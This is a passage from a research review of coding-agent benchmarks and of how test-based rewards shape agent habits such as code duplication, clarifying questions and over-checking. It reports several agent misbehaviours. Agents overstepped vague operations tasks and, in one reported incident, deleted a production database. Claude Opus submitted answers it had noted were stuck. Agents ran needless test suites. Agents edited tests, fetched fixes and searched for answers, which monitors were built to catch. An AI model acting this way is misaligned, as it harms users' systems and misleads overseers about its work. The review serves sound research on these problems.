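Evidence from other projects is less clear. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written code with older human-written code of similar size from the same projects. Across more than 50 measures of the code itself, they found only small differences overall, which doesn't rule out a larger difference in duplication. They identified the AI code from comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", and people who label their AI code may be unusually careful with it.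 Most of the AI code came from chatbots, so the comparison is weak evidence about agents that can read the whole project.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Code complexity rose by 41.6% and warnings from automatic code checks by 30.3%, but the share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly. Projects also added 28.6% more lines on average, so the amount of duplicated code could have grown even if its share stayed the same.

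The results may disagree partly because the methods detect different kinds of duplication. People often duplicate code by copying and pasting, which a line counter catches easily. A model that rewrites a function in different words leaves few matching lines, so Huang and colleagues chose a similarity score. Line counts could therefore understate agents' duplication, while similarity scores could overstate it. Nobody has yet checked a large sample of real agent pull requests by hand.

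Reviewers could catch what the measures miss. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one, a reviewer pointed an agent to a more commonly used version of a function. Such comments became more frequent as projects grew, on both agents' and people's pull requests, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two trends. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method missed around 40% of such references on agents' pull requests. The method also can't distinguish a suggestion to use a function from a passing mention of it.

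If duplication makes agents' code harder to maintain, the effect hasn't yet shown up in how often projects revert that code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests from five agents for 90 days. Projects reverted 11.5% of people's pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's, and the other three agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan didn't measure duplication, and 90 days is a short time to look for its effects.

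## Do agents ask when a task is unclear?

An agent that overlooks a helper function could have found it by reading more of the project, but some information isn't in the project because only the user knows it. A task is underspecified if it lacks information the agent needs to do it as the user intends.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AMBIG-SWE*, ran an early test of what agents do with such tasks. They took the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had already judged detailed enough to solve, and had GPT-4o shorten each one to a vague summary. Six models then worked on the issues in three settings:

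- **Full:** the agent got the original issue and couldn't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent got only the summary and couldn't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent got the summary and could question a simulated user, who had the original issue and also knew which files needed changing.

The agents went ahead without asking on most issues unless their instructions told them to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore made asking compulsory in the Interaction setting. Agents solved up to 74% more issues there than in the Hidden setting. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

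Some of that gain came from being told which files to change, which an agent could find out by reading the code, rather than from learning missing requirements. When Deepseek-v2 asked questions but didn't ask for the files, it did worse than when it asked nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 depended much less on being told the files. It asked for file locations on 12% of issues, and solved 67% of those and 61% of the rest.

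The models also struggled to tell vague issues from detailed ones, except for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which were 89% and 84% accurate. The summaries may have been harder to work from than real vague issues, which the researchers found contain more code snippets, error messages and links. But the original issues are public, so some models may have filled in missing details from memory.

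### Gaps that only a person can fill

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed the 300 tasks in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* so that an agent could hardly ever pass them by guessing or remembering. Half are software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, used instead of SWE-Bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of the Verified problems. In the other half, the agent must answer a question by writing a database query in SQL.

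Annotators planted three to five blockers in each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirement that the agent can't settle by exploring. For example, one task requires the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another is about countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently, and a third is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

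The annotators rejected any blocker whose answer an experienced developer could guess, such as a common default setting. They also made sure the answers to the remaining blockers didn't appear anywhere in the project. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if the models they used for checking almost always failed it without help and at least one model did well when given all the answers.

Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions through a tool called ask_human(). A language model compared each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targeted a blocker, the tool returned the stored answer. If it didn't, or if it was too broad, the tool returned "irrelevant question".

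Agents discover many blockers only after they start exploring. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database and its documentation, but 11% when it had only the task description.

### How HiL-Bench scores questions

An agent could resolve every blocker by asking about everything, but nobody would want to work with it. Trinh and colleagues therefore measure two things:

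- **Precision:** the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker.
- **Recall:** the share of the task's blockers that those questions resolve.

They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. If a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, with one useful question per resolved blocker, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then (2 × 0.80 × 0.08) / (0.80 + 0.08), or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. If the agent had resolved those four blockers with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

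The formula can also favour an agent that learns very little. An agent that asks one good question and then stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. That is more than double the score of the agent that resolved four blockers with 50 questions. (Both would fail the task, because passing requires all five answers.)

### What happened to the pass rates

The table shows the results for the four main models. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

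| | Passed with full information | Passed with the ask tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
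| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

All four models could solve most of the tasks when they had the information. When they had the ask tool instead, the best score on software tasks was 9.4%, from Claude Opus 4.6, down from 69.1% with the information.

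The pass rates understate how well the agents asked, because a single unresolved blocker fails the task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Recall better measures the share of blockers the agents dealt with, and on software tasks it ranged from about a quarter to a little over a third.

The models also differed in how many questions they asked and how relevant those questions were. Software tasks had an average of 3.6 blockers. GPT-5.3-Codex asked too few questions, averaging 1.5 per task, though more than half were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.7 per task, but only about a quarter of them were about a blocker.

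Newer models have improved. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks with the ask tool, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and its recall doubled to 55%. Better coding can't explain much of the rise in pass rate, since GPT-5.4 already solved two thirds of the tasks when it had all the information. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15% of the software tasks, up from 9% for Opus 4.6, although its recall didn't change.

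### Agents that know they are stuck

Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong. The GPT models failed mostly by acting on false beliefs. In one database task, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation stated that the column didn't exist in the production database. The ask tool made little difference to these models' failures, presumably because they didn't notice the gaps they needed to ask about.

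Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, averaging 6.6 per task, but many were too broad. Without the tool, it often explored the database and never ran the query it needed. It was more likely to run a query with the tool, but the query was often wrong.

In 45% of one category of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. That is nine of only 20 runs, all on database tasks and all without the ask tool. Claude couldn't have asked anyone in those runs, but it could have reported the problem instead of submitting an answer as if the task were done.

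Claude stood out less when the models could ask, with a share of 40% compared with 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 31% for Gemini, again in small samples. The researchers read every software-task run in this category and found none in which the model said the task was infeasible. The agents submitted their work despite evidence that it was wrong, such as failed tests.

### What agents find out when told to ask

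*SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 tasks based on jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Several of the researchers work at Upwork.

The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask any number of questions of a simulated client that has the full requirements, and a second model checks the client's answers before the agent sees them. Once the agent decides it has enough information, it must build the software without contacting the client again. It succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

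GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. Their margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain. The lowest-scoring of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, passed 39%.

To see how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models with no client and with the complete requirements.

| Tasks passed | No client | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
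|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use. The acceptance tests require the software to start in a particular way and use particular input and output formats, and agents could get some of those details only from the client. A real user could often fix such a mismatch in a minute.

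The agents also stopped asking too early. When the agent ended the conversation, the client had fully explained, on average, only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents could work out some of the rest from the project files, but the large gains from complete requirements suggest that at least the two cheaper models would have benefited from asking more.

Agents sometimes misunderstood the answers they got. Li and colleagues quizzed each agent on the requirements, using a copy of the session so that the quiz couldn't help with the coding. Even on requirements that the client had fully explained, between 3% and 6% of the quiz answers were wrong.

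The timing of questions also made a large difference. When the two cheaper models could alternate between asking and coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers kept overturning earlier decisions, and that the agents confused old assumptions with current requirements.

The SWE-Clar result and the HiL-Bench result both fit an agent that explores first, then asks, and only then writes code. In HiL-Bench, Claude missed most of the blockers if it couldn't explore first. Agents in SWE-Clar could read the project files before and between their questions, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

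SWE-Clar doesn't show whether these models would ask without being told to, because it instructed them to clarify anything important. In Ambig-SWE, models hardly ever asked unless they were given similar instructions, but those models are several generations older.

### When a wrong guess does damage

A reviewer can often catch a wrong guess in code before it causes trouble, but if the task is to delete files or change a live system, the damage may be immediate. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS in which an agent, reportedly working on a task in a test environment, deleted the company's production database and backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

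The UnderSpecBench benchmark covers 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared production system. For example, one wording might name the exact item to delete, while another says only "the old one" when several items would fit. The agents ran in isolated environments and could act without approval.

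A program then compared the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. It was an overstep if the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

| Harness and model | Asked a question | Safe success | Overstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
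| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

Ji and colleagues' headline result is that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, the range was 27% to 46%. Both ranges depend heavily on the mix of prompts, since only two of the 32 wordings are fully explicit about both the action and the target. They aren't estimates of how often agents cause damage in practice, and all three models tested are now old.

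When the instruction identified the target precisely, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes, compared with 9% when the target was vaguest. Agents usually picked a plausible target and went ahead.

How much damage a mistake could do hardly changed whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or production system. A careful human operator would presumably hesitate more in the second case.

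Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the effect of a vaguer intention was less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30% of runs when the intended action was clearest, 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness, and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues propose that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is unclear, such as which branch to delete, but nothing specific to ask about when the intention is vague.

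The harness also had a large effect. Codex-5.1-mini asked roughly three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it was more likely to stop after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they didn't test this.

DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked for clarification, and it had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first. The next section covers what a model might learn from a reward that also counts only completed tasks.

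### How often agents ask in everyday use

Data from real use are more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

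These results suggest that at least one company's coding agent sometimes asks. They also reflect deliberate training, in which Anthropic gives Claude ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

Agents most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The rest included requests for approval and for passwords or other access.

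The data also can't show how many questions Claude should have asked but didn't. If Claude guesses and the user never notices, the session looks the same as one in which no information was missing. Users made 32% of their interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and a question might have prevented some of those. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the figures. The figures also rely on Claude's own classifications.

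The deployment data and the benchmarks conflict less than they first appear to, because how often an agent asks is a poor guide to whether it asks the right things. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many questions in HiL-Bench too, but most of those on software tasks missed the blockers.

Most benchmarks also don't reflect how people use coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do. A user who sees the work in progress can supply missing details without being asked.

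*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the task turned out to need. But 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project itself. Asking about those would have given users work that the agent could have done.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop where payments keep timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries them. The shop's records show that most of these payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't realised this, and asking what they want might not reveal it.

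Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, in which the agent could discover every missing requirement from the project. Agents could also question a simulated user who only partly understood the task. On their first submission, eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than they did with complete instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64% to 11%. The researchers then examined 100 failed runs across all 12 models they tested. In 21 of them, the agent never fixed the problem even though it had run a check that showed it.

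## What does a reward for passing tests teach?

The Qwen Team points out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that a reward based on tests checks whether a patch passes, but not how the agent produced it. Asking the user a question, importing a library or writing 3,000 lines of custom code therefore affects the reward only by changing the chance of a pass. To work out what the reward encourages, we need to know how often each choice leads to a pass.

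### When asking earns more than guessing

Suppose a task leaves out one requirement that the tests check, such as whether a sales report should include tax. Let q be the chance that the agent guesses it correctly, and s the chance that the agent passes once it knows the answer. If a wrong guess always fails, an agent that guesses passes with probability s × q. An agent that asks and gets an answer passes with probability s, but pays the cost of the question, c, measured in the same units as the reward. Asking therefore earns more if s − c is greater than s × q, which is the same as:

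c < s(1 − q)

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 80% and q is 70%. An agent that guesses then passes 56% of the time, and one that asks passes 80% of the time, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the reward by less than 0.24. If the agent guessed correctly 95% of the time, that limit would fall to 0.04.

A plain pass-or-fail reward doesn't penalise questions, so c is close to zero unless the agent is about to run out of turns, since each question uses one. If somebody is there to answer, this reward should favour asking about anything the agent is unsure of.

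But if nobody can answer, the agent learns nothing from its question and still has to guess, so it earns s × q − c, which is never more than it would have earned by guessing at once. In a harness without a tool for asking, the question ends the run, the tests fail on the unfinished code, and the reward is zero. An agent trained only under these conditions has nothing to gain from asking.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a general version of this. If a grader gives one point for a correct response and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", then declining to answer is never the best choice, because it always earns zero, while a response with any chance of being right earns more on average. The paper notes that requests for clarification also get no credit under this kind of grading, and lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that use it. The result depends on there being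 no penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, declining would be better whenever the chance of being right was below half.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that guessing on an open-ended task, such as writing code, beats declining only if the model has some idea of the answer, whereas a blind guess on a multiple-choice question has a fixed chance of success. Some training tasks give the model almost no idea of the answer. The Qwen Team found instructions that referred to private Slack discussions, and tests that expected a typo in the program's output. If every attempt at such a task fails, the reward neither encourages nor discourages guessing.

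Many tasks have more than one gap. Suppose a task has four independent gaps, the agent guesses each correctly half the time, and it always passes when all four are right. These numbers are also invented, although the software tasks in HiL-Bench had a similar number of blockers. An agent that guesses all four passes about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). One answered question raises that to 12.5%, two to 25%, three to 50% and four to 100%.

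The first question adds only 6 percentage points, while the fourth adds 50. An agent that starts by asking one question per task therefore gains little, which could make thorough questioning hard to learn even when the user answers every question.

*SpeakRL* (2025) called it uncertain whether simple outcome rewards could teach agents to ask useful questions. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They gave a 36-billion-parameter model vague versions of real software issues, let it question a simulated user who had the full issue, and trained it to find the functions that needed changing.

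One version of the training rewarded the model only for finding the right functions. The model's score for finding them rose from 39 to 57 out of 100, but its questions did not improve. The share of sessions that put little burden on the user went from 43.7% to 42.5%. A session didn't count as low-burden if the agent asked something the user couldn't answer or would have to research, or if it got the task wrong without asking anything.

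Another version also rewarded the model for respecting the user's preferences about how to communicate, but still put no price on questions. As training went on, the model asked more of these burdensome questions. That is what the formula predicts when c is zero, since a useless question costs the agent nothing. The experiment covers one model that located code rather than writing it, but it is evidence against the idea that a reward for success always discourages asking. The missing user may matter more than the reward. (A later section covers what happened when Sun and colleagues put a price on bad questions.)

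### How GRPO compares attempts

The formula for asking compares average rewards, but how those rewards change a model depends on the training method. One common method, GRPO, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task.

The model first makes a group of attempts, for example eight, and each gets a reward. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for every attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

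Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. In the usual form of GRPO, all the steps of an attempt share one advantage, so training on a passing attempt also reinforces steps that didn't help it pass.

If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) states this rule explicitly. The rule holds even if four of the attempts imported a parser and the other four wrote one by hand. It also holds if all eight fail.

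Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that four attempts build and four reuse, but some of the reusing attempts can't install the library. Three of the building attempts pass, and only one of the reusing attempts does. Half of the eight attempts pass, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each pass therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure has an advantage of −1.

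| | Passed | Failed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Reusing | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

The update makes building more likely and reusing less likely, even though the reward contains no term for either. If the installs had worked, and three of the four reusing attempts had passed but only one of the building attempts had, the update would have done the opposite. The next section covers why installs might fail in training.

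GRPO also compares only the attempts the model makes. If the model builds its own tool in all eight attempts and five pass, the update favours the more successful ways of building, but none of the attempts shows what reward reusing a library would have received.

### Silent forks

Two choices can earn the same reward even when one is much better. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in agents that test and check their work more than a task requires. They define a silent fork as a step where some of the agent's possible actions are proportionate to the task and others are not, but all lead to the same outcome.

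For example, a user asks an agent to run one test once and report the result, and the test passes. The agent can now finish, run the test again or run the project's whole test suite. All three normally earn the same reward, although the last might take several minutes.

Luo and colleagues prove that the policy gradient at such a step is zero. The policy gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the model's probabilities to raise its expected reward. Suppose the agent will pass 90% of the time whichever action it takes. Its expected reward is then 0.9 whether it always, sometimes or never reruns the test. Changing the probabilities of these actions can't raise the expected reward, so on average the reward doesn't push them in either direction. The same is true of methods that credit each step by how much it improves the chance of success, because no action at a silent fork improves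 it.

Luo and colleagues generated 368 tasks from 34 Python and Go projects to see how agents behave at these steps. Most ask the agent to run a test and report the result, or to add an entry to a list and then run a test. Each of these tasks has one version that states how much checking to do and another that leaves it open. A program replays the agent's commands and marks the first one that goes beyond what the task requires.

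Over-checking made almost no difference to success. Among the training runs of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 97.8% of those with excessive checks passed, compared with 96.5% of the others. Four leading models also passed nearly every task, whether or not they over-checked. At 316 of the 317 steps where the small model first did too much, neither the extra check nor the alternative changed the project's files, and success depends only on those files. But when the instructions left the amount of checking open, the small model's runs with excessive checks typically took 1.5 times as long as its proportionate runs on the same task.

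Luo and colleagues then put the four leading models in the same positions where the small model had taken excessive actions, and recorded what those models did next. The table shows how often their "decisive" actions (testing, checking or submitting) were excessive.

| | Amount of checking stated | Not stated, whole test suite | Not stated, repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.6% | 81.4% | 8.2% |
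| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.1% | 90.5% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.1% | 91.2% | 72.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.1% | 89.9% | 34.6% |

The middle column, with its headline figure of up to 91%, probably overstates the problem because it leaves out actions such as reading files, which made up 54% to 73% of the models' responses at these steps. Excessive responses made up 22% to 41% of all responses. Many of the instructions also asked only whether "the tests" passed, which an agent could reasonably take to mean the whole suite.

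The last column is better evidence of over-checking. In one case, the user had asked for a test to be run "a few times", and it had already passed three times in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 ran it ten more times in three of its four responses. The models differed much more on these steps, so some over-check more than others.

Luo and colleagues also tried changing the reward so that an attempt earned a point only if it passed and contained no excessive or missing checks. After 12 rounds of GRPO, the small model over-checked as much as before. On the open-ended tasks, all the attempts in 71% of the groups received the same reward, usually because each contained at least one excessive check.

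Suppose an agent acts proportionately half the time at each of five silent forks, and is rewarded only if it does so at all five. It would earn the reward in about 3% of attempts. About 17% of groups of six attempts would then contain both a rewarded and an unrewarded attempt, and the model would learn nothing from the other groups. So a habit can survive even when the reward penalises it. A later section covers a training method that did reduce the excess.

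### From repeated tests to libraries

Luo and colleagues studied repeated tests and checks, not the choice between a library and custom code, so applying their result to that choice is an inference that holds only in part.

Rerunning a test doesn't change the code, so it doesn't change the outcome. But importing a parser and writing one produce different programs, which will rarely have exactly the same chance of passing. The chances may still be close, since agents in RepoReuse could duplicate much more or less of their own code with almost no change in their test results. In that case, the choice would barely affect the reward, and training would push the agent only weakly toward one option.

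In a simple mathematical model of a two-way choice, the size of the push is:

p(1 − p) × (pass rate when building − pass rate when reusing)

Here p is the current probability that the agent builds. A positive result makes building more likely, and a negative one makes reuse more likely. If building and reuse have equal pass rates, the result is zero and neither becomes more likely, as at a silent fork.

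If an agent writes its own cache in 20% of cases before reinforcement learning, and the choice never affects the tests, that figure should stay near 20% after training. The lack of a difference in reward could therefore explain why training fails to remove a preference for custom code, but not where the preference came from. It also couldn't by itself explain why custom code's share of picks was about twice as large for Claude Fable 5 as for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

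Luo and colleagues' experiment has the same gap, because they didn't train a model on passing alone to see whether over-checking would increase. The small model already over-checked in 70% of its open-ended test runs before they trained it further.

If reuse improves the chance of passing, the reward should favour it. A parser that thousands of projects rely on will handle cases that a new one misses, and some of those cases may be in the hidden tests. Rewards for passing tests would therefore teach agents to build their own tools only if building passed more often in training than reuse did, which failed installs could cause.

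Under this formula, reuse can also spread slowly even when it is better, because an agent that rarely tries libraries gets few chances to learn that they work. If the agent builds half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If it builds 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so the same difference in pass rates pushes it towards reuse about 25 times more weakly.

### How a habit can spread without a reward of its own

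So far, we have considered each choice separately, but a model uses the same parameters for every task. An update from one task can change what the model does in another, including at a silent fork. A habit can therefore spread because it often appears in successful attempts, even if it doesn't help them succeed.

Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes it. For a trait that anyone can read off from an answer, such as whether the answer contains a hand-written parser, the equation is:

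change in the trait's average level = covariance between the trait and reinforcement

Reinforcement here means the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of an answer. If the update tends to favour answers with the trait over answers without it, the covariance between the trait and reinforcement is positive. The trait becomes more common, whatever the reason for the connection.

One experiment trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were correct 10% or 25% of the time, the model did not learn to follow them. When they were correct 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three training runs at each level produced a model that followed almost every hint, even wrong ones. One of the three runs at 50% did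 too. The model could have learned the arithmetic instead, since it reached 99% accuracy when trained without hints.

The habit of building tools could spread in a similar way. If custom code passes tests more often in sandboxes where installs fail, a model might learn to prefer it and keep writing it on a developer's laptop, where installs work. Soubki and colleagues didn't test coding agents, and their equation accounts for changes that have already happened rather than predicting new ones.

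One way to check which habits a reward for passing encourages is to compare how often attempts with each habit pass. In the Qwen Team's training data, 60% of a coding model's attempts passed on average, compared with 72% of those that retrieved a ready-made solution and 52% of those that overfitted to the visible tests. A reward for passing would therefore tend to encourage retrieving solutions and discourage overfitting, although the figures don't show that either habit caused the difference. Agents may overfit more on hard tasks, for instance. The team doesn't give a pass rate for attempts that used custom code, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the reward encourages or discourages writing it.

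Chance can also influence what a model learns about a choice that doesn't change the test results. If some attempts in a group pass and others fail for unrelated reasons, the choice gets an effectively random advantage. These advantages should cancel out over many groups, but experiments with random rewards raise doubts about whether they always do.

*Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. The model already wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of its answers before training, and spurious rewards raised that to over 90%.

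The paper attributes this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each token. If the limit is 20%, a token with a 50% probability can rise to 60%, but one with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%. Likely tokens can therefore gain more probability in each update, which could strengthen habits that are already common.

Researchers disagree about this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether clipping provides a meaningful learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes it as unresolved. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for a Llama model.

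Prior exposure can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains on newly generated problems. The researchers trained two versions of an OLMo2 model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. With one set of answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With another set, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7.

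So the effect of an uninformative reward depends partly on the model that training starts with. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies that a model already has. None of these experiments involved libraries. But if the same effect occurs in coding agents, training could make an agent that already tends to write its own parser do so more often, even if the parser never helps it pass a test.

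## Do training environments and benchmarks favour building and guessing?

Whether a reward for passing tests favours building and guessing depends on the training environment, including whether the agent can install packages and whether anyone can answer its questions.

The leading laboratories publish little about their training environments. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a complete training recipe, partly because so many of the strongest systems are closed. Most of the evidence on training in this section comes from such published recipes, and outsiders cannot say how closely the environments at OpenAI or Anthropic resemble them.

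### From a merged change to a training task

The Qwen Team's tasks in *The Verification Horizon* start from pull requests that developers have already merged. An automatic pipeline turns each merged change into a task:

1. It splits the change into a "fix patch", which contains the repair, and a "test patch", which contains the tests that came with it.
2. It restores the project to its state before the repair. It also deletes later changes from the project's history, so the agent can't read the answer there.
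3. It installs the project and its packages in a Docker container, a self-contained environment that starts out identical every time.
4. It writes a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail. The script must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. If it doesn't, another agent tries to correct the script.
5. In training, the agent receives the task description and the container, and the script's result becomes the reward.

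Some developers also keep the tests out of the container until the agent has finished. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this because agents had edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of runs.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates training tasks from working features in open-source projects, so it needs no merged change. Its pipeline deletes the code behind a feature, then writes a description of what the feature did and tests based on how the original code behaved. The model in training has to write the feature again. The researchers made 5,545 tasks this way from 3,185 projects, with a median reference solution of 142 lines.

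Both methods determine most of the available packages before the agent starts. The container includes the packages the project needs, and Ye and colleagues deliberately keep those that a finished solution requires. For example, if the project's developers used a parsing library, the agent will find it installed. If they wrote their own parser, the library is probably missing, and the agent has to install it or write a parser too. These tasks therefore seem to offer little practice in choosing a new dependency, although none of the papers measures this.

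### Closed networks

Developers restrict the network mainly to stop agents from downloading the answer. Du and colleagues found that agents fetched the reference fix in 1.9% of runs, so they added a firewall that the agent can't change. The Qwen Team turns off network access for tasks that don't need it.

The same restriction can block packages. It is hard to block access to the fix while still allowing packages, because a project's latest release would often include the fix. When Ye and colleagues check their tasks for leaks, they look for installed copies of the project that the agent is supposed to rebuild.

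Failed installs are the most direct way a sandbox could train agents to build their own tools. But Du and colleagues don't say whether their firewall allows package downloads, and none of these recipes includes data on how often installs failed. A developer could also avoid failed installs by keeping a local copy of the package registry inside the sandbox.

Not every environment cuts off the network either. Song and colleagues left it on so that agents could install packages. To keep agents from looking up the answers, they blocked two commands that display a project's history, and an agent that tried one got a message to use something else.

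The Qwen Team also penalises certain searches. During training, a monitor checks the agent's commands for attempts to find the original pull request or open web pages that reveal the fix. On average, 37.8% of the trained model's benchmark runs included such attempts without the monitor, and 1.3% did with it. The share of tasks the model solved without these shortcuts rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

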